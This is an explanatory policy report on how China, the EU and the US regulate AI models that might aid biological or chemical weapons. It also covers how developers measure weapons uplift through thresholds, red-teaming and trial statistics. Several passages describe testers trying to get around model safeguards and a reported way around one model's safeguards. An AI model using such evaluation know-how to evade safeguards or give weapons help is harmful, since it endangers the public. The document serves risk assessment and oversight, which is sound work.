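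In March 2022 the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian accused the United States of controlling 336 biological laboratories in 30 countries and demanded an explanation. The American government says that the laboratories belong to their host countries and that it funds safety and disease surveillance. Russia has made similar accusations for years, in what SIPRI describes as a disinformation campaign. No public evidence shows that these laboratories make weapons.

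China argues that suspicions like these are the reason to have a verification system. The accusations have helped its cause. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) lists Russia's 2022 accusations among the events that brought governments back to the subject of verification.

But inspections might not end such disputes. In November 2018 Georgia invited foreign experts into the Lugar Center, an American-funded laboratory that Russia had accused of weapons work. The visitors reported nothing inconsistent with peaceful research, but Russia kept making the accusation. A standing inspectorate could do better if it chose its own experts and had a right to return, though other governments would probably find its reports more persuasive than the accuser would.

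## How Chinese law carries out the treaties

China joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 1984 but has no single statute that implements it. The Criminal Law punishes people who make or spread pathogens and poisons, the Biosecurity Law governs laboratories and biotechnology, and export controls cover what leaves the country. These statutes do not mention AI. China regulates AI through separate rules, which so far deal mostly with political content, and has not yet passed a general AI law.

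| Law | What it controls | Who decides | Penalties | Treaty duty it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Law, as amended in December 2001 | Illegally making, trading, storing, stealing or spreading pathogens and poisons | Police, prosecutors and courts | Prison, up to the death penalty | Punishing private weapons-makers (BWC, CWC, Resolution 1540) |
| Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021 | Biological weapons, pathogen laboratories, risky biotechnology | Health, agriculture and science authorities | Fines up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) or 20 times the illegal gains; research bans, up to life | Banning biological weapons and securing materials (BWC, Resolution 1540) |
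| Export Control Law, in force since December 2020 | Exports of military, nuclear and dual-use goods, technology, services and data | Civilian and military export control authorities | Fines up to ten times the illegal sales for exporting without a licence; prosecution | Keeping sensitive items from weapons-makers (BWC, CWC, Resolution 1540) |
| Dual-use export regulation and control list, in force since December 2024 | Dual-use exports in detail, on a single list | Commerce Ministry; industry ministry for controlled chemicals | The same, plus fines for failing to report problems | The same |

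### Crimes with pathogens and poisons

China amended its Criminal Law on 29 December 2001, less than four months after the attacks of 11 September, and presented the changes to the United Nations as counter-terrorism measures. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs now lists them among the laws that implement the BWC as well. *Amendment III to the Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2005), the ministry's English text, sets a sentence of three to ten years in prison for spreading pathogens or poisons in a way that endangers the public, even if this causes no serious harm. If people die or are seriously injured, the sentence ranges from ten years in prison to death. Illegally making, trading, transporting or storing such substances is also a crime if it endangers the public.

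Because the amendment does not mention weapons, prosecutors need not prove that someone meant to use bacteria as a weapon, only that the person made or kept them illegally and endangered the public. But these offences concern physical substances, so a person who has only a design for a virus has not committed them. Other articles of the Criminal Law punish preparing a crime and teaching criminal methods, both of which require intent. They could apply to someone who knowingly coached a poisoner, but not to a company if no employee knew that its model gave the same advice.

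### Laboratories and biotechnology

The National People's Congress' *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) is mostly about epidemics, laboratories and genetic resources. Asia CHS, a health security research centre, traces the law to the lessons of SARS and avian influenza, and says Covid-19 sped up its adoption. One short chapter covers weapons and bioterrorism. The law defines a biological weapon by its purpose, much as the BWC does, and bans developing, making, acquiring, storing or using one.

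The law also bans instigating, financing or assisting others to acquire biological weapons "in any way". This covers help to private people, which the BWC's text on assistance leaves out. But the law's chapter on penalties sets no specific punishment for assistance. An offender would be prosecuted under the Criminal Law or, if the help counted as forbidden biotechnology research, fined at least 1 million yuan.

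The rules on who may work with pathogens are stricter than the treaty requires. The National People's Congress barred individuals from setting up a pathogen laboratory, experimenting on pathogens, or buying equipment on the government's control lists. Only organisations legally established in China may do medium- or high-risk biotechnology research. They must assess the risks first and either obtain approval or file a record with the authorities. Experiments on highly pathogenic microbes need permission from a provincial or national health or agriculture department, and the laboratory's director must approve everyone who enters.

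These restrictions are useful against AI misuse because a novice who followed a chatbot's instructions at home would break the law with the first pathogen experiment. The authorities would not have to prove a hostile purpose, but they would still have to find out about the experiment.

In the final chapter of the Biosecurity Law, the National People's Congress left the armed forces' biological activities to the Central Military Commission, which writes its own rules but must follow the law's principles. Civilian regulators therefore have little authority over the military medical institutions whose toxin research worries the US State Department. The legislature amended the law in April 2024, according to NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*, so some details in the 2020 English text may be out of date.

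### Export controls

The National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) covers technology, services and technical data as well as goods. Sending a controlled item abroad counts as an export, and so does giving it to a foreigner inside China.

Exporters need a licence for anything on the control list. The government can also put temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years at a time. Under a catch-all rule, exporters must apply for a licence for any other item if they know, should know or have heard from the authorities that it might help someone make weapons of mass destruction or commit terrorism. This rule therefore works like the treaties' general-purpose criterion.

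The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) replaced four older sets of rules on nuclear, missile, biological and chemical items. The Commerce Ministry normally has 45 working days to decide on a licence, and applicants must document who will use the item and for what. A buyer that does not cooperate with checks can end up on a watchlist, which makes further licences harder to obtain.

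The regulation also bars Chinese firms from accepting a foreign government's export-control inspections without the Commerce Ministry's consent. Exporting countries use these inspections to check that a buyer has not diverted sensitive equipment. A serious violation of the rule can bring a fine of 3 million yuan. China is willing to let OPCW inspectors into its chemical plants under a treaty, but wants control over inspectors sent by another government on its own authority. This position fits its preference for treaties, though it makes it harder for suppliers to trust Chinese buyers.

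### Enforcement

Courts have used the 2001 amendment against ordinary poisoners. In September 2002 a food seller in Nanjing put rat poison in a competitor's breakfast dishes and killed more than 40 people. A court convicted him of spreading dangerous substances, and he was executed a month after the attack.

Public cases involving weapons of mass destruction are much harder to find. China's State Council Information Office writes that departments promptly investigate export violations, but the non-proliferation chapter of its white paper gives no figures and names no cases. The best-known use of the new export rules came on 3 December 2024, two days after the dual-use regulation took effect, when the Commerce Ministry banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The ban shows that the ministry can act fast on something its leaders consider strategic, but it is weak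 evidence of whether customs officers would notice a suspicious fermenter.

Divided responsibility may also weaken enforcement. Asia CHS finds gaps where regulators' responsibilities meet and where biotechnology develops faster than oversight. The Foreign Ministry names nine bodies in the group that coordinates BWC implementation, including the ministries of defence, commerce and public security but not the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main AI regulator.

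### What the AI rules require

The main binding rules are the interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. Providers must prevent many kinds of content, including content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which in practice happens before launch.

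A national standard sets out how to do the assessment. It is formally voluntary, but regulators use it when they consider registrations, so companies have good reason to follow it. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Most of the risk categories concern politics, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. A 90% pass mark suits those subjects better than weapons, where a single complete answer could do great harm. A 2024 version of these requirements included an instruction to developers to pay attention to longer-term risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons, but no test for them.

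Enforcement has followed the same priorities. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the CAC acted against more than 3,500 AI products for problems such as failing to register or offering face-swapping tools.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is only advisory. Two bodies under the CAC published it in September 2025: TC260, a committee that writes many of China's AI standards, and the national computer emergency centre. It lists loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons among the dangers of AI. According to China Daily, it explains that the broad datasets used for training may contain basic knowledge about such weapons. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment of the problem.

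The framework proposes keeping sensitive weapons data out of training. This would help with some specialised knowledge, but the framework also warns that terrorists could use models that look up documents while answering. Such a model could still find a paper that had been removed from its training data. The advice on open-weight models is even weaker. The framework warns that they make it easier for criminals to train malicious models, but its proposed countermeasure is to better assess how flaws spread from one model to another, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

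Chinese advice can become binding fairly quickly. TC260 published a plan for technical standards four months after the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, and rules on labelling AI-generated content were in effect within a year. Version 2.0 added risk grades, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes as one of its most significant changes. The grade depends on how intelligent an AI system is, what it is for and how widely people use it. Ten days after publishing Version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grading method into a formal standard. But labelling is much easier to regulate than weapons, and Sheehan and Singer expect control of political content to remain the priority.

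### The promised AI law

China still has no national law devoted to AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted in November. The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's economic planning agency, promised in July to speed up work on an "AI Law", according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November, commission official Wang Ruomeng repeated that promise and also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

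Wang also said that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). Companies would get a transition period and "sandboxes", where they could test products under looser rules. Wang promised continued support for open AI development, in which China has a large stake. Chinese open models had 17.1% of worldwide downloads over a year, compared with 15.8% for American ones, according to a study cited by ifeng. The ifeng report doesn't mention weapons or give a date for the law, and the disclosure duty remains a plan until the law or a binding standard appears.

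At the same briefing, Wang called for multilateral rules, shared safety standards and coordinated warnings between countries, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). China often takes this position abroad. At home, Beijing goes further than the weapons treaties require, since none of them obliges a company to test a chatbot or register it with a regulator. Chinese specialists are considering more such measures. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University report on the misuse of AI by non-state actors, devotes a chapter to domestic ways of reducing the risk.

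### A Chinese laboratory publishes a biological model

Suppose a university laboratory in Shanghai trains a model on viral genomes. The model can suggest changes to a virus, which helps with vaccine design but might also help someone make a virus more dangerous. The laboratory wants to post the weights on an American website, where anyone could download them for free.

The Criminal Law would probably not apply to the release of the model's weights, since they are neither a pathogen nor a poison. If a stranger later used the model in an attack, prosecutors could charge the stranger. To convict the researchers as accomplices, they would have to show that the researchers had meant to help.

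China's Biosecurity Law might apply to a project that trains an AI model to redesign viruses. The law defines biotechnology research to include scientific work that involves understanding, altering or synthesising living things. The definition doesn't require a wet laboratory, so the project plausibly qualifies. The science, health and agriculture ministries would then have to decide how risky it is. If they classed it as medium or high risk, the laboratory running it would need a risk assessment and either approval or a filed record. The definition would be much harder to apply to a general chatbot with extensive virology knowledge.

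Even for the virus model, the law regulates research more clearly than publication. Its ban on assisting others "in any way" does not explicitly require that the helper know about the weapon. Read literally, the ban could cover publishing the weights, but it could also cover publishing a virology textbook, so officials would probably require such knowledge anyway. Article 62 is a better option for them. It requires government departments to list technology that could be used to make biological weapons, and they could include certain models.

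Export law is the most likely obstacle. Posting the weights on a foreign site sends them abroad, and the 2024 regulation treats donations as exports, so it applies even if the laboratory charges nothing. Unlike the Australia Group's rules, the regulation has no general exemption for published information, although the control list could define technology more narrowly. The Commerce Ministry would have to decide whether the weights count as technology on the list. If they did not, the ministry could seek approval for a temporary control. China has restricted algorithms before. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, the commerce and science ministries added recommendation technology to a separate list of restricted exports.

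The catch-all rule could also apply, but it gives laboratories a reason not to test their models. If a test shows that a model can make a virus more dangerous, the laboratory knows about the risk and needs a licence, whereas it can plead ignorance if it never runs the test. The words "should know" limit that defence, but officials would then have to establish what a careful laboratory would have discovered.

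Licensing is a poor fit for open weights because an applicant has to document the end user, and a public download could have millions. If the Commerce Ministry required a licence, the laboratory probably could not publish on a foreign site. Publishing anyway would bring a fine of 500,000 to 5 million yuan and possibly prosecution. The fine would not be larger because larger fines are based on sales, and a free model has none.

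The generative AI measures would probably not apply, because they exempt research organisations that do not offer a service to the public in China. A company that later built a public chatbot on the weights would have to register the chatbot, but the weights would already be public. The laboratory could also ignore Framework 2.0's advice about training data without breaking any law.

Officials could still stop the release informally. When the Commerce Ministry sees a risk of illegal export, it may summon an organisation for a "regulatory interview" or send a warning letter, and a state university would be unlikely to defy the ministry. But the ministry would have to learn about the model in time, and no statute clearly requires the laboratory to test the model for weapons risks or report it before publication.

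### The same release in the United States and the EU

American law has a specific biological weapons crime, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. It regulates laboratories mainly according to the agents they handle. Anyone who holds a pathogen or toxin on a federal list must register and pass security checks, but hobbyists may legally experiment with many less dangerous pathogens, and Chinese law forbids such experiments. American export rules generally exempt published technology and software, so an American laboratory could usually post the same weights without a licence. China's rules give officials more power to stop the release but make it harder for a laboratory to know in advance what is legal.

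The EU has a common export regulation, but its member states issue the licences and punish weapons crimes under their own laws. The EU goes further than China in regulating the models themselves, because its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, even if they publish the weights. A model that handles only viral genomes probably does not count as general-purpose, so the laboratory might escape that duty too.

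## Why Western governments relied on AI developers

When Western governments began to worry about AI and weapons in 2023, a few companies held the most capable models and knew how to change the models' behaviour, so governments first asked these companies for promises. The European Union and several American states have since turned many of those promises into law, but the US Congress has not.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

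In July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their models for dangers including biological misuse before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. Eight more companies signed in September. The commitments did not include inspections or penalties.

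Biden went further in October, when he ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or a thousandth of that for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The 28 countries that signed its declaration, including China and the United States, named biotechnology as an area of particular concern and agreed that developers of the most powerful models had an especially strong responsibility for safety. Britain and the United States also announced government institutes to test models.

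At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Most were American, but Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu AI of China also signed. Each company promised to decide which risks would be intolerable, to publish a frontier safety framework by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its own thresholds. Several missed the deadline. The day after the companies signed, 27 countries and the EU cited AI that helps non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons as an example of a severe risk. China did not join that statement.

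### Testing the explanations

The simplest explanation is that the companies understood their models and controlled them. A developer can see what users ask and change a model overnight, while few officials in 2023 had ever tested one. Later documents support this explanation. California's legislature found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks, according to AGORA's text of the state's AI safety law, *California SB 53* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, explains that the law lets companies design their own safeguards because they hold much of the expertise.

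Speed also mattered, because AI models change within months, while the failed BWC protocol took more than six years to negotiate. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument supports making rules flexible rather than voluntary. The EU did this by putting the basic duties in a law and the details in a code that is easier to revise.

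Western governments mostly feared private users. AI companies could refuse to serve these users, while weapons inspectors would never encounter them, which helps explain why governments did not start with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). But UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already obliged governments to legislate against private weapons-makers, so their fear of private users does not explain why they settled for promises from AI developers.

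The deadlock over verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention probably had little influence on Western governments' decision to rely on AI developers. The Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety from November 2026, lists five earlier efforts it builds on, none of them a weapons convention. Officials working on AI safety seem to have built their own system without deciding whether the older system of weapons treaties had failed.

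There is much better evidence that governments wanted to protect a leading industry. California's governor vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened the bill's successor, SB 53. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York's legislature passed a requirement for outside audits, but it was dropped in negotiations that had "heavy industry influence", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

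The US government's distrust of international oversight came after the commitments of 2023, so it cannot explain them. Biden's government was more willing than Trump's to work through the UN, and it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in 2024. On 24 September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Trump had made his offer on BWC verification only a day earlier, but Fluegel found no further American action on it by December 2025. Distrust of international oversight helps explain why the United States has not since moved towards a treaty.

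### How promises became duties

| Rule | What it requires on chemical and biological risk | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess the risk, reduce it to an acceptable level and report to the regulator | EU AI Office, usually with outside evaluators | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
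| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | State attorney general | $1 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | New state office and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly audit | Independent auditors and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Registration from 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 |
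| US executive order of June 2026 | No specific duty; centres on cyber abilities | National security agencies | None | In force, but voluntary |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", which its developer must assess and reduce. The July 2025 code of practice explains how. Developers that sign it must examine every such model for four kinds of risk, including whether the model would make it much easier for someone to design, acquire or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They must also send a report on the model to the European Commission's AI Office before putting it on the market.

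A company can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but must then show another way that it complies with the Act. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to withdraw it. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. It addresses "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could contribute by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical or biological weapon. Developers must say how they define dangerous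 abilities, what safeguards they will apply and how they use outside testers. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and they may not make misleading statements about the risks.

These definitions leave gaps in biology. SB 53 covers only models trained on broad data for general use, so it excludes a model trained purely on viral genomes, however dangerous. Biden's order had a special threshold for such models, but SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws have none. SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, so the help it most clearly covers is troubleshooting.

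The reporting rule has a larger gap, because weapons assistance counts as a "critical safety incident" only once it has caused harm. A developer must report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. If a company caught a user planning to make a toxin and closed the account, SB 53 would not require it to tell anyone, even though the police would want to know.

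New York copied most of California's wording. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and puts a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services in charge. That office can add reporting requirements, so even without a new law it could probably require developers to report foiled plots. The attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, and registration for developers has opened, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

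Illinois passed its law in July 2026 and is the first state to require independent audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that auditors may see unredacted documents and developers may not make auditors' pay depend on the result.

Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model could guide a novice through making a toxin, and the developer wants to release it with a weak filter. In California, the release would be legal if the developer had promised only a weak filter in its framework and its public statements were honest. The attorney general could sue if the developer broke its own framework. In Europe, the AI Office could decide that the filter was inadequate and order the model off the market.

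The penalties differ just as much. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.005% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, while Europe's maximum is 3%. California's fine would hardly deter a company of that size, though a public lawsuit might.

### Federal policy in Washington

No federal statute requires AI companies to test their models for biological risk. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed that federally funded institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. It also called for the government to evaluate leading models for national security risks, including biological ones. The plan directs federal agencies but gives AI companies no legal duties.

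Trump also directed agencies on 11 December 2025 to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the state laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them. Not all of the industry opposes them. OpenAI has endorsed the three states' approach as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

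On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that lets the government examine powerful AI models before release. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, agencies are to build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, and developers may volunteer unreleased models for review. TechTarget reports that an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to review models, but the final order allows 30 and rules out mandatory licensing.

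Later that month, the government used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The dispute concerned a possible way around a model's safeguards, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not block only foreign users at short notice. In a second letter on 26 June, the government exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

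The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing" without authority from Congress. The episode shows that Washington can stop a release without an AI law. But it relied on official discretion and concerned cyber abilities, so it gives developers little idea of how the government would respond to a model with dangerous biological abilities.

### What the government institutes can demand

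Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. Both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025.

Developers give the institutes access to models, often before release and sometimes with safeguards switched off, so that testers can measure what the models themselves can do. Specialists give the models tasks relevant to weapons, while other testers try to get around the safeguards. The institutes then tell the developers what they found, so the developers can fix weaknesses before launch. Government testers can also draw on classified knowledge about weapons that most companies cannot access.

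The American and British AI institutes depend on developers' consent to test models. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to models before and after release. Britain set up its institute without legislation. Neither institute can by itself demand a model, delay a launch or fine a developer, so a company that disliked its findings could release the model anyway. Among the bodies that test models, only the EU's AI Office has the legal power to require access.

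### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. An early report, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), counted six countries and ten companies as signatories, but the official text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Japan's Sakana AI, which Stanciuc had counted.

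The signers promised to develop a common framework for evaluating models, with particular attention to misuse in areas including chemical and biological weapons. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, which would help outsiders, who struggle to compare tests that companies now describe in different ways.

The declaration sets no common limit on risk and has no penalties. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration "lacks teeth". It mostly restates the Seoul commitments, and fewer of the leading developers signed it.

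### Companies as judges of their own products

Critics object that a company decides which abilities are dangerous, tests for them, interprets the results and then profits from the release. It can reach a convenient answer without lying by choosing an easy test or setting a high threshold. A cautious company also risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Chinese critics also question who gave these companies such authority.

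Defenders reply that companies are no longer the only judges of their own safeguards. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as relying on developers to design their safeguards while giving government bodies the power to verify the developers' claims. The California law also makes it illegal to mislead the public about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. Outside testers also get access to many models before their public release.

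California has shown that it will sue a leading AI developer. Its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 and sued the company on 15 November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The case concerns cyber incidents, and no court has decided it yet.

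The defenders' reply is convincing about dishonesty but much less so about low standards. American state laws mostly hold a company to its own promises, which may discourage it from promising much. Neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its framework, according to the law firm Akerman. Lawmakers also removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, although contractors may test models for dangerous abilities.

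Illinois's audits should help from 2028, but they will measure each developer against its own framework. Qualified auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins points out that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while researchers who do may lack auditing experience or be too close to the companies.

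## How developers test whether a model could help build a weapon

Before releasing a major model, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test whether it could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and they use the results to decide how tightly to restrict it. Leading models outscore most virologists on questions about laboratory problems. It is much less clear whether this skill lets more people make a weapon, and the largest laboratory trial so far found no significant benefit for novices.

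### From threat model to system card

A developer begins with a threat model, which describes who might attack, with what kind of weapon, and what stops them now. Typically, the attacker is a person with some scientific training who wants to make a known pathogen but lacks the laboratory skill. The developer then sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which quantify the likelihood or severity of harm. Developers mostly use capability thresholds, probably because testing a model is much easier than estimating the chance of an attack.

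Automated question sets are the cheapest tests, and a developer can run them on every version of a model. In red-teaming, specialists question the model at length and judge whether its advice would work. In a controlled uplift trial, the developer gives some participants the model and others only the internet, then compares their results. Like the government institutes, developers often test a version without safeguards. Finally, the developer decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and publishes a system card reporting the tests and the decision.

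Pre-release testing happens quickly. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received access to OpenAI's newest model on 26 October, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It sent its first findings four days later and its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Three weeks is long enough to run question sets but not a laboratory trial, which can take months.

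### How the thresholds differ

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | What crossing the lower one triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | CB-2: the model could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons | Stronger biology safeguards for general users; looser ones only for vetted users |
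| OpenAI | High: the model could give novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Critical: the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a threat without human involvement | Safeguards before release and protection against theft of the model |
| Google DeepMind | The model could help people with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale | None | Measures against misuse and a recommended level of security |

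Anthropic's wording comes from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. OpenAI's comes from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", and the table gives its September 2025 wording. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the newer version, published in April 2026, as still built around these levels.

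Anthropic and OpenAI use nearly the same two categories, one for models that could help novices build known weapons and one for models that could help experts develop new ones. Google DeepMind's threshold is harder to test because it depends on how much harm would follow as well as on what the model can do. It also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together.

OpenAI's 2025 wording measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. This is useful because a developer that compared each model only with the previous one could find a small change every time and never notice how much the total had grown.

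None of the thresholds contains a number, so someone has to decide what counts as "meaningful" or "severe". Companies can also revise the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy. It makes sense to revise a threshold as knowledge improves, but a company that does so while its models are approaching that threshold should expect suspicion.

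### Why a few dozen participants settle little

Uplift is how much better people do with a model than without it. If 40% of participants succeed with the model and 20% succeed with only the internet, the uplift can be stated as a difference of 20 percentage points or a ratio of 2. A rise from one success in a thousand attempts to five is a fivefold uplift but a difference of only 0.4 percentage points. The difference is more useful for estimating danger, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes.

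Take a trial with 20 people in each group, in which eight succeed with the model and four without it. The standard error of the difference is √(0.4 × 0.6/20 + 0.2 × 0.8/20), or about 14 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, so it runs from −8 to 48 points. The model might have hindered people slightly, or it might have helped them enormously. Larger trials with the same success rates would give narrower intervals:

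| People in each group | Successes with and without the model | 95% interval for the difference | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 and 4 | −8 to 48 points | 0.7 to 5.6 |
| 80 | 32 and 16 | 6 to 34 points | 1.2 to 3.3 |
| 200 | 80 and 40 | 11 to 29 points | 1.4 to 2.8 |

A small trial that finds no significant uplift does not show that a model is safe. The result is even less reliable when success is rare, because it then depends on a handful of people. Researchers can learn more from each participant by grading the work on a scale, but work that earns a better grade may still fall well short of success.

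### Question sets and written plans

The best-known question set is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. It excludes explicitly hazardous material, and 172 of its 279 questions require interpreting images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Test-takers must pick every true statement from a list, so guessing rarely works. Virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and outperformed 94% of the virologists.

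A high score shows that a model can solve a problem that an expert has described well. Novices may not know which details to give the model, and may not notice when its answer is wrong. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) therefore tested novices using models in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Across eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the models alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

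That result is strong evidence about knowledge, but it comes from few people. Ten participants did the written and multiple-choice tasks, which made up six of the eight sets, and another 47 did the programming tasks. Ten other people might have used the models much better or worse.

Anthropic has run trials closer to a real attack, in which participants write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon and specialists grade it. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports one trial in which participants with the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet, a ratio (or "uplift") of about 2.5. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only eight to ten participants. The ratio also compares scores, not successful attacks, and one wrong step can make a mostly correct plan fail. In an Anthropic trial reported two months before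 the system card, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

Models can also help people with training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial in which PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 without it. The difference was statistically significant even with 33 participants, but the graders considered none of the plans fully viable. This result deserves at least as much attention as the results for novices, because trained biologists are better able to carry out a plan.

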